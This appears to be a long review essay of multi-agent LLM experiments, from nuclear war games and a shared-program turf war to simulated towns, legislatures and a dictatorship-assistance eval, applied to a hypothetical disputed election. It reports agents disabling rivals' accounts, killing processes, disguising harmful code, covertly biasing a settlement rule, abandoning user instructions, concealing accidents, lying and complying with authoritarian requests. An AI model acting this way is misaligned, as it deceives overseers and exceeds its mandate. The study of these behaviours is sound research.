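Agents with only two moves cannot escalate gradually. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave its agents 30 moves, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games.

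Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides act at the same time. Each option has a number from −95 to 1,000 that the models don't see. The table shows how often each model reached certain levels.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
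| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Threats were almost universal and all-out war was rare, but the figures for intermediate levels of escalation are harder to interpret. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but that count appears to include every move at level 450 or above, and two of those moves are threats. At 850 a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strike and gives a last warning. Claude described the 850 option as "staying below actual nuclear use". The share of games in which a state fired a nuclear weapon could therefore be lower than 95 percent.

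Accidents also distort the last row. Each move at nuclear levels had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming up to three steps more extreme. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen level 725 in one game and level 950 in the other. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side responsible knew that it was unintended. The prompts invited models to consider revealing this, but no model told its opponent, and opponents read the accidents as aggression. Including accidents would also suit a game about civil war, since a militia can open fire without orders. The log would then have to distinguish accidents from the agents' choices.

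Models generally escalated step by step, with some exceptions. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 moved nuclear weapons forward on turn 17, returned to a conventional assault on turn 18, and launched several nuclear strikes on turn 19. This was one of the choices that an accident then escalated to all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack. An early-warning system that looked only for steady escalation would also have missed the danger.

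GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had an announced deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models, and its median highest escalation level was 175. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median rose to 900. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would mean the destruction of the government. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from these differences. Chupilkin's comparison isolates the effect better because the agents differ only in what they know about the end of the game.

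One of Payne's deadlines resembles a winner-take-all election, because whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get an entire mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and won by choosing limited nuclear use. Coast's or Inland's agent would have the same reason to gamble if the game stopped on election day. A test of whether losers accept defeat has to continue into later elections, and the agents have to know that it will.

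### Why nobody conceded

The models often reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for concessions or withdrawal. Their mildest move was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in 6.9 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder for models than escalation, or that they treat any concession as fatal to their reputation.

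The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side with the more extreme move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A lead of five points wins the game outright. The game has no ending for a negotiated settlement, so a side that concedes moves closer to defeat and gains nothing in return. Several briefings also say that looking weak will encourage further challenges.

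Combat weakens both armies for later turns, but territory alone decides who wins, so the destruction doesn't count against the winner. Fearon's bargaining range, the set of deals both sides prefer to fighting, exists only because war leaves both sides worse off. If losses don't affect the result, that range disappears. A better test of whether models can concede would subtract the damage from both scores and let the two sides sign an agreement.

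Threats seldom seemed to work. The opponent de-escalated on the turn after 77 of 285 explicit threats (27 percent) of the form "if you do this, we will do that". When a model had acted at level 450 or above, its opponent de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases. Knowing whether the threats had any effect would require comparing these rates with those on similar turns without a threat. Even a large effect would be hard to see under rules that punish backing down.

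Payne's players are states, each with its own territory, army and government. If a crisis ends, they can withdraw behind a border, but Coast and Inland would still share a capital, a police force and an election board. Civil wars also begin between sides with very unequal forces, while both of Payne's players start with large nuclear arsenals.

Research on this kind of escalation goes back at least to 2024. In studies that Payne summarises, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than human security experts. The behaviour of those models is weak evidence of what current ones would do.

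### A turf war over one program

Payne's briefings invite confrontation, but the agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) fought without such encouragement. Three copies of the same Claude model each had instructions to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

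The agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Incompatible orders were enough to start the conflict, without any history of hatred. This is stronger evidence of spontaneous escalation than conflict in a game where players are told the enemy wants to destroy them.

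Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: force, in which one agent locked the others out; passivity, in which all but one gave up; truce, which required everyone's agreement; and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. In some runs with the more capable Mythos models, an agent first locked out its rivals, then restored their access and negotiated. Such a run counts as force or as a truce depending on when the program checks.

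In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute by agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and let the winner keep control. Fearon describes this kind of solution for prizes that nobody can divide. The agent that favoured the language Rust proposed criteria that looked neutral but would probably help Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason. It won, and the others conceded.

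These episodes come closer to bargaining over election rules than anything in Chupilkin's or Payne's games. The agents negotiated a procedure for choosing a winner, one of them tried to bias it, and the losers accepted the result. But they also abandoned their users' instructions. If Coast's agent gave up Coast's claim to power this easily, peace would result from the agent's failure to represent Coast.

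The players were software agents serving different users, much like teams within one company. When they called a truce, they could ask a human to decide who was right, but Coast and Inland have nobody above them whose decision both would accept. Losing also did the agents no harm, whereas members of a real faction that lost might expect prison or exile.

### Fear between neighbours

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment closest to conflict inside a society, although it has no governments or armies. The researchers divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two groups with no prior history or ideology and followed them for three days. The agents had jobs, met in places such as the café, and planned their own days.

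The experiment compared two kinds of perceived threat. Material threats (called "realistic" in the study) concern physical safety and resources, while symbolic threats concern values and traditions. Throughout the simulation, the program inserted statements into each agent's perception and memory that either asserted a threat, such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", or denied one. Some towns had one kind of threat, some had both, and some had neither.

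Material threat increased hostile acts about twice as much as symbolic threat, with estimated effects of 0.33 and 0.16. The interaction between them was −0.15, so adding symbolic threat to material threat made almost no difference. Symbolic threat increased hostile acts almost entirely by making agents favour their own group, while material threat also increased them directly. Hateful language rose under both threats but didn't predict more hostile acts an hour later. In every condition, hostility peaked early and then tended to decline.

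Abdurahman and colleagues also directly pushed the model's internal activity towards patterns they had linked to each kind of threat. Both interventions made the model's replies somewhat more hostile, by 0.55 standard deviations for material threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat. In the simulated town, material threat had the larger effect, so the claim that material fear dominates rests on the agents' behavior there rather than on this test.

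For Coast and Inland, the result is mainly a warning that the wording of a briefing may affect an agent's hostility. Inland's agent may be more hostile if told that the cities will take its supporters' land than if told that they despise its traditions, although neither statement describes anything that happens in the game. The town experiment also introduced the fear through instructions, without an actual shortage or attack, so it measures how a model acts out a fear it has been told to feel.

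Peaceful contact between the groups predicted less hostility in the following hour (an effect of −0.46), even after controlling for the previous hour's hostility and differences between agents. But the researchers did not decide who met whom, so agents may have sought contact when they were already calming down for some other reason. Testing whether contact causes peace would require assigning some agents to meet, as American states do with people when they require poll workers from both parties.

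Physically separating the groups reduced hostile acts overall. In versions where one group had 80 percent of the agents, most of the hostility came from the larger group, especially when the groups lived apart. The differences between individual members of large and small groups were not statistically significant, so the larger group may have been responsible for more hostility partly because it had more members.

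The players here are groups of citizens, so the experiment is closer to civil war than games between states are. But the hostile acts are small-scale. In one example, an agent interrupts a discussion and shouts about a plan to dismantle the other group. No one can raise a militia, capture a police force or form a government. The researchers chose Mistral models because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility, so the same town might be much calmer with one of those.

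### Promises with and without an enforcer

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making selfish agents cooperate. Six models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the four, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games.

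| Arrangement | What it adds | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; each game is played once | 7% |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, with a record of past behavior | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80 percent chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediator | A third party that moves for the players who let it | 70% |
| Contract | Payments between players that depend on their moves | 80% |

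A contract works by changing how many points each move earns. If the two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 point and the victim with 2. If both defect, the transfers cancel out and each has 1. Each player now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

The mediator publishes its plan in advance. It might cooperate for both players if both hand over their decision, but defect for a player who hands it over alone, so neither risks being exploited by trusting it. The models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on which to use. One good proposal was often enough, but the models struggled in a game where the two players had different roles. In that game, the contracts that most models proposed made cooperation the rational choice only 50 to 67 percent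 of the time. Coast and Inland also have different roles, since one governs and the other does not.

The two most successful arrangements depend on the software to collect the payments and make the mediator's moves, so nobody can break the agreement. If Inland seized power, no program would collect Coast's compensation. The real equivalent of the mediator would be an outside force that controlled both sides' militias. These results show what agents can achieve when agreements are enforced, but two armed factions have no such enforcement.

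Repeating a game can sustain cooperation without an enforcer. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting once gains a player 1 extra point. If the other player then never cooperates again, the defector loses 1 point in every later round, and an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round means four more rounds are expected. Cooperation should therefore be clearly the better choice. The models still achieved only 59 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, partly because weaker ones such as GPT-4o played badly. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that gradually switched to the better-scoring models, the figure rose to 99 percent.

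This result is encouraging for elections, which also repeat, but it supports repeated play as a safeguard against small violations, such as refusing to certify one result, more than against a takeover. The victim of a defection in this game returns next round with all its options intact, whereas a party ousted in a coup may never get another chance to act. Chupilkin's agents cannot punish an attack because their game ends with the first one. The players in *CoopEval* are also abstract and are told to maximise their own points.

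More information didn't always help. Agents achieved 32 percent of the gain when they had a record of only their partner's past moves, but 23 percent when the record also covered how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. A full history of Coast's and Inland's broken promises might confuse the agents more than it deters them.

### One agent for each side, or one for both

Another way to avoid conflict between agents is to have one agent serve everyone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own. The users shared a limited resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project. Their wishes partly clashed but left room for compromise.

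The single agent did better than the teams in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5 and a shared computing budget, it achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, compared with 30 percent for a team whose members could exchange messages and 7 percent for a team whose members could not. In the clinic, however, silent teams that shared patient notes did as well as or better than teams that could exchange messages for four of the five models.

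Few of these failures resembled war. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario. A political game scored only on total prosperity could likewise count an efficient takeover as a success.

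Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a leader with no jobs of its own to the teams sharing the budget. When the leader was told to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. Neither solution transfers easily to hostile factions, because somebody would have to tell the single agent or the leader how to weigh Coast's interests against Inland's, which is what the factions are fighting about. The users in these experiments were also individuals sharing a service, and none risked losing their freedom or their life.

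Their most useful remedy for a war game is a much simpler rule, which blocks an agent's final order until it has read all its messages. In the group orders and bookings, a user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated failed runs with the rule in place, 73 percent succeeded with Opus 5 and 62 percent with Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 percent when they repeated the runs unchanged. A war game could similarly block an attack until the agent has read the other side's latest offer. Without such a check, a researcher could mistake an unread offer for a rejected one.

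## Experiments on holding power and authoritarian takeover

Inland already governs, so it could take over the country without winning a war by never holding the next election. This would be worth doing if the takeover were likely enough to succeed. An LLM agent that cancels an election in a game may be seeking power for the character it plays. It may instead be seizing power for its faction, because its briefing told it to win and cancelling the election was a way to do so. Or it may be obeying a request for help from the faction's human leaders.

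An agent might hold on to power for itself, help a human take power, or seize power for the faction it represents, and each of these needs its own test. A model that refuses to help a would-be dictator might still cancel an election unprompted when it is losing a game, and a model that never seizes power in a game might draft an emergency decree for anyone who asks. Researchers have studied the first two behaviors but hardly ever the third, which Coast would have most reason to fear from Inland's agent.

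### Politicians with a past

*Democracy-in-Silico* studies agents that want power for themselves by having them play politicians with fears and hidden agendas. Its miniature state has ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 plays the politicians, citizens and media, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mediates and judges. One character grew up as the child of political prisoners, and another negotiated a ceasefire that collapsed. The prompts also give characters beliefs, such as that power is the only currency that matters, and fears, such as becoming the authoritarian they swore to prevent.

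Each run lasts ten legislative sessions. In the fourth, the budget falls 40 percent short. In the ninth, water runs low amid rumours that a council member is diverting supplies to political allies.

The design has two voting systems, two charters and two debate formats. One voting system awards seats to the winner of each district, and the other awards them in proportion to votes. The minimal charter has a few weakly enforced rules. Under the principled charter, legislators and the prime minister are instructed to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. Debate is either free or led by the mediator, which looks for common ground and drafts compromises.

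To measure misconduct, a program scans speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, such as suppressing the opposition or bypassing the legislature. It grades each match as low, medium or high in severity. The paper describes the resulting Power-Preservation Index only in words, as a severity-weighted score. As a formula, that would be

PPI = *aL* + *bM* + *cH*

where *L*, *M* and *H* are the numbers of low, medium and high matches. The paper gives no values for the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and does not explain whether it divides the total by the number of messages or sessions.

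Suppose the weights are 1, 2 and 3. In one session Inland's prime minister complains that hearings help the opposition (low), proposes a rule against opposition delays (medium) and moves to ban Coast from a debate (high). The session scores 6, even if the legislature rejects both measures. In the next session the prime minister announces that polling day will follow the recount, but never names a date. That announcement may match none of the categories and score 0, although it ends elections. Because the program also scans the media, a journalist's report of the attempted ban might raise the score again.

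The published results cover three of the eight possible combinations, all with winner-take-all districts.

| Measure | Minimal charter, free debate | Principled charter, free debate | Principled charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

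The principled charter halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again. The study has no results for proportional representation, so it cannot show whether the voting system matters, which is what Coast and Inland would most want to know. It also cannot show what a mediator achieves without the charter. The averages come from only a few runs.

Part of the charter's effect is probably automatic, because the charter tells politicians to include minorities and the index counts proposals to exclude them. An agent that merely follows its prompt will therefore score lower. DeepSeek-R1 followed the charter even while playing traumatised and ambitious characters, which is a real finding, but only about obedience to a prompt. A constitution restrains Inland only if judges, soldiers or crowds are ready to act on it. In the simulation, the researchers wrote it directly into the politicians'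 instructions.

The charter's effect may not be entirely automatic, since polarisation and welfare also improved, though the paper does not explain how it calculates them. The mediator lowered the index further without adding any prohibitions, but it kept citing the charter in its compromises, so it may have worked mainly as a reminder of the charter. Testing a charter that covered only four of the eight categories would help to settle this. If language in the other four became just as rare, the charter would be doing more than banning what the index counts.

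The index also counts hardball politics together with attempts to stay in power. In the least restrained version, one legislator demanded votes for a bill and told colleagues that if they refused, "I'll gut your districts' projects one by one". That is blackmail, but she was trying to win a vote, not to prevent the next election.

### Leaders who face re-election

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups whose leaders have a resource they can take. In the basic version, eight agents share a stock of 100 units, which works like the fish in a lake. In each cycle, every agent privately decides how much to take. The remaining stock then multiplies by a random factor between one and three, up to the limit of 100. With average growth, a full stock can support a harvest of 6.25 units per agent each cycle.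 The game lasts at most six cycles and ends early if the stock runs out.

In the version with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates. Their characters range from altruists, who put the group before themselves, to competitors, who want to do well while others do badly. Each candidate publishes a plan, the other four agents vote, and the plan of the candidate with the most votes guides that cycle's catch. Only the winner sees what everybody actually took, and then reports it to the group. In half the runs, the instructions permitted lying. The agents pursue their own characters' goals, so this too is a study of agents holding power for themselves, although the most successful candidates used it to benefit the group.

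Across 640 runs with three models, groups with elections harvested 55.4 percent more than groups without leaders and survived 128.6 percent longer. They also harvested 16.7 percent more than groups with a permanent leader and survived about 35 percent longer. That second comparison averages over good and bad permanent leaders, which the table separates for GPT-4o with honest reporting. The figures for elected leaders combine three mixes of candidates.

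| Leader | Group's total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected each cycle | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, group-minded | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

A permanent leader who cared about the group did better than elected ones. Elections helped because they usually kept the worst candidates out. Group-minded and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often got none.

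The permanent competitive leader is the closest the study comes to a dictator. It took about 35 units per cycle, over a third of the lake, and about 43 when it was allowed to lie. The other seven agents also took more than the lake could support, since they must have taken about nine units each for it to run out in the first cycle. Groups with no leader also usually destroyed their lake within two cycles.

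Elections gave little protection when the candidates were mostly selfish and could lie. With GPT-4o, these groups harvested 122 units and survived 1.8 cycles, about the same as groups without leaders that could also lie (118 units and 1.9 cycles). Voters can remove a bad leader only if they find out what the leader did and have someone better to choose. Coast and Inland voters may meet neither condition. Whoever controls certification also controls information about the count, and each side's supporters may prefer a bad leader of their own to a good one from the other side.

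The groups also differed in membership. A group without a leader had eight neutral agents, while a group with elections had four neutral agents and four candidates, some of whom took very little for themselves. Those candidates' restraint would have helped preserve the lake even without a vote. Catches were less equal with elections than under a permanent group-minded leader, partly because altruists took little and competitors took a lot. A comparison group with the same eight characters and a randomly chosen leader would isolate the effect of voting.

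The program held an election every cycle, and leaders in these games could not cancel it. The experiment can therefore show whether leaders abuse their office, but not whether they would give it up willingly.

### Five towns

Agents had much more freedom in *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a report by the company Emergence AI. It describes five simulated towns of ten agents each that ran for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The roles, rules and starting conditions were otherwise the same. Agents could work, write, vote on laws, hit each other, steal and set buildings on fire. They did not represent any faction or human.

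*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's longer paper on the same towns, defines crime as a successful punch, theft or arson. Failed attempts and intimidation do not count. The paper also counts lies confirmed by the town's records, mostly from agents who begged for credits while claiming to have none.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed lies |
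|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crime and survival had little to do with each other, so the table is not a ranking from order to civil war. Grok's town had roughly 46 crimes a day over the about four days it lasted, and Gemini's had the same rate over 15 days, but all of Grok's agents died and none of Gemini's did. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes and were all dead within a week, because they neglected to do what they needed to survive. Agents had to spend credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), who rebuilt the town from the published material in *Guardrails Between Agents*, concluded from the original logs that deaths came from lack of energy rather than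 from crime.

The prompts also encouraged some of the violence. They described it as criminal, but listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, which every agent needed. They instructed the "conflict mediator" to manufacture conflict, including by physical confrontation, and another role to use its resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. Every town had the same prompts, so the contrast between Claude and Gemini still reflects a difference between the models, but the totals do not measure how violent agents are without encouragement.

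A few agents can commit most of a town's crimes. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues attribute 237 offences to individual agents, and two of the ten agents committed 91 percent of them. That total is well below the 352 in the company's report, and it includes at least one act of intimidation, which the definition excludes. In one study with the rebuilt town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that the agent whose role was to create conflict committed 827 of 917 crimes.

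Emergence AI ran each town "several times" but gives no number, and its figures come from one run of each that it considered representative. It reports the same general pattern in every run. In the rebuilt town, three runs with no enforcement of the rules ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, which suggests the details could vary widely. That version used a newer Grok model, fewer tools and only three days, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the original ones. Still, the variation makes it unwise to read much into the difference between 352 crimes and 183.

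Emergence AI also argues that peaceful agents can learn coercion from others, because agents running on Claude committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own. Akkil and colleagues' logs contain three such crimes in more than 8,000 actions by the two Claude agents. One agent committed all three, threatening and robbing a neighbour that had twice burned down its home, which looks more like retaliation than learned coercion. Grok's agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. They broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and in 0.4 percent in the mixed one. But the first figure covers all ten roles and the second only three, none of which was the conflict-maker, so the influence of other agents may not be the only reason they behaved better.

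### A takeover that would look like good government

Agents in the towns had a legal route to power, which has received less attention than the arson. A proposal passed once 70 percent of agents supported it, and it could change the constitution, redistribute credits or permanently remove an agent. Seven agents could therefore have voted to remove the other three. In the removal that Emergence AI describes, the agent Mira cast the deciding vote to remove herself.

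The same threshold protects laws that have already passed. If seven agents adopt a law that benefits four of them, those four can block its repeal forever, even if the other six want it gone, just as Inland can block any change to the packed map.

Akkil and colleagues sorted the towns into types such as "stable deliberative governance" and "collapse", but had no type for a takeover. They classed a town as stable if its agents kept proposing and voting, nobody died, crime stayed near zero and the rules kept growing. A town where a permanent bloc of seven agents outvoted the other three on everything could meet all these conditions.

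Claude's town fitted that description, with 98 percent of votes in favour across 58 proposals. Emergence AI itself suspects rubber-stamping. The voting procedure may explain some of the unanimity. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had approved it, so opponents who had not voted by then would be missing from the 98 percent figure. The average proposal received 5.7 votes. To distinguish consensus from domination, a researcher would need to know who gained from each law and whether the same agents kept losing.

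Some agents tried to corrupt the voting. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote deals and no completed bribes. One deal was a swap of one vote for another, and the other was a payment that the recipient returned. Counting corrupt messages would therefore greatly overstate how effective these agents were.

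### When a human asks for help

A would-be dictator may need an AI model that is willing to help more than one that seeks power itself. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall) tested how five models from March 2026 respond to people who want help gaining undue power over others. Its 138 scenarios draw on historical authoritarian methods and include mass surveillance, disinformation and the targeting of critics, on behalf of companies as well as governments. Other language models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

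When a request stated its purpose openly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of the time. Grok 4 complied with half of the requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. Euphemisms made all the models somewhat more compliant. Spreading a request over several messages made no difference to Claude or GPT-5.4, but Grok resisted much less and DeepSeek not at all. When asked to make a routine change to a program whose code made its repressive purpose plain, every model complied almost every time. Occasionally a model voiced concern but still did the work.

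Hall concludes that models fail to recognise authoritarian projects in code. That is plausible, but fixing a bug in a surveillance system also contributes less to repression than designing one, so a model could notice the purpose and still judge the task harmless. Requesting the same small repair with its purpose stated openly would separate the two explanations. Hall had also not yet checked the automated scores against human ones.

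Whether a model should refuse is disputed. Hall sets out the case that elected governments and courts, not AI companies, should decide what officials may do, and that a model often cannot tell repression from ordinary administration. A request from Inland to "review the voter roll before certification" could be either. The opposing case is that as models do more of a government's work, they need values of their own, or they will serve anybody. Hall's middle position is that models should at least be able to recognize what they are helping to build.

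In June 2026 Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had begun using these scenarios to train and test Claude, and that the newer Opus 4.8 did better on them. A higher score is less meaningful once a model has trained on the test, so the newsletter proposes keeping future scenarios secret. It also acknowledges that such tests don't cover the head of an AI company or a powerful official, who could bypass a model's safeguards.

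Refusals create a problem for simulated bargaining too. If Inland's real leaders would cancel the election but the model playing their agent won't, the game will record too few takeovers. The result would also depend on the briefing's wording if the model complied with euphemisms but refused plain requests. For example, an instruction to "postpone the vote until conditions are secure" might lead to a takeover when the model would have refused to "abolish elections".

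### An agent that takes over for its side

No agent in these experiments seizes a government for a faction. The closest case is Anthropic's turf war, where some agents serving different users locked out their rivals, but they were competing only over a computer program. *Democracy-in-Silico* has parties but scores only what agents write. The leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' experiment hold a real office but must win votes to keep it. In the towns, agents committed hundreds of crimes but had no government to capture.

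Disorder is a poor proxy for takeover. Coast's agent could permanently sign away control of the election board without violence and without triggering a keyword match, and a town with widespread arson can still vote out any leaders it has.

Researchers can test for a takeover more directly in a game, because they can save its state and replay it. After a run, they could restart from the last round before an election, give every vote to the opposition and see whether the government changes. If it doesn't, the run ended in a takeover, even if the agents call it something else. For this test to work, the agent in office would need moves that let it refuse to leave, and the game would have to continue long enough for the other side to resist.

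Changing the agent's briefing would then show whose interests it was serving. In one set of runs, the agent would play Inland's prime minister, with a career to protect. In another, it would represent Inland's voters, with instructions to get them the best possible deal and no mention of cancelling elections. In a third, Inland's leaders would order it to postpone the vote. If takeovers happened only in the third set, the danger would be that the agent obeys such orders. If they also happened when it represented the voters, the agent would have treated an ordinary instruction to get the best deal as a reason to end elections.

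## Comparisons with human players and real civil wars

If 30 percent of runs of a game about Coast and Inland ended in civil war, that figure alone could not show whether LLM agents are unusually warlike. Human players might end up in civil war more often in the same game, and real factions might do so less often. Few countries ever face such a crisis, so the historical record is hard to use as a benchmark.

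### A conquest game with people and models

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) compares human negotiators with LLM agents in a game based on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each is secretly assigned two regions, and the first to capture both of its regions wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Each turn, a player adds troops and can then attack its neighbours, send troops to support another player, or open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can promise anything, but the game does not enforce their promises.

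Forty students and faculty members from one university played 82 games, each against three agents. The researchers then replayed the games from the same starting positions, replacing the human with an agent drawn from six models made by Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also tested the strongest of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, separately.

| Measure | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
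| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Offers accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that people bargain harder and are significantly less reliable partners than LLM agents. The evidence for unreliability is weaker than that suggests. People kept significantly fewer agreements than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap with the average agent could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The difference in accepting offers outright also narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.057). The clearest differences are that people walked away more often and hardly ever promised to help an opponent. (The study's introduction puts the human deal rate at 73.5 percent, but its detailed results give the 83.5 percent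 in the table.)

A simulation that replaces both factions' negotiators with agents will therefore probably produce too many agreements. The agents' deals also contained more separate commitments, an average of 2.25 compared with 1.52 for people. Coast's and Inland's agents might settle the map, the board and the militias in one agreement before human negotiators had settled the map.

But people in this experiment negotiated only with AI agents. Godazgar and colleagues found that people offer worse terms to players labelled as AI, so the human players here might have been more generous, or more honest, with other people. Every player also has to attack someone to win, so the game cannot show whether people are more peaceful than agents.

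A single extra instruction changed the agents' behavior by more than the difference between agents and people. When the researchers told agents to negotiate aggressively, the share of offers they accepted outright fell from 68.5 to 51.5 percent. When told to deceive where necessary, agents kept 62.2 percent of their agreements instead of 70.6. Both results are below the human figures. Such instructions could make agents more like people on one measure but less like them on another. Agents told to seek more support from opponents also promised more support themselves, although they already promised far more than people did.

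### Experts and models in the same crisis

Two other studies compared people and models in the same international crises, none of which involved a disputed election. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models, all now obsolete, played the same game by simulating whole teams.

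The result was mixed, although other researchers often summarise it as showing that models are more aggressive than experts. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were not better substitutes for people.

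The simulated teams also lacked the variety of real ones. One model wrote the lines for every member of a team, and the members rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the members as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the team did.

A model that plays every team as the same average team might produce a war rate far from the human one, even if its average choices looked human. Suppose 30 percent of human teams are hawkish, and only those teams go to war. The model might go to war in almost every run or in almost none. Chupilkin's basic game had a similar pattern, with war in nearly all of GPT-5's games and none of Sonnet's.

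Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, on four exercises that instructors had written for American graduate students. Each group of students played a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same briefings and options. In the first round, they matched the students' choices in 25 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent.

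Each menu had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students' choices 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models predicted those choices about as well as chance. Part of the drop came from an exercise about a wildfire, which had the highest agreement of the four exercises but lasted only one round, so it raised only the first-round figure.

The study also needs a comparison between groups of students playing the same actor. It compares 63 first-round decisions by 22 actors, up to three each, which suggests that only one group of students played each actor. If two groups would have agreed with each other only 40 percent of the time, a model that matched one of them 40 percent of the time would match it as often as another group of students would. Like the models, the students chose more severe actions in the second round, and their escalation was neither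 the strongest nor the weakest.

A model that matches people under one wording of a prompt may not match them under another. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

### When people play out a disputed election

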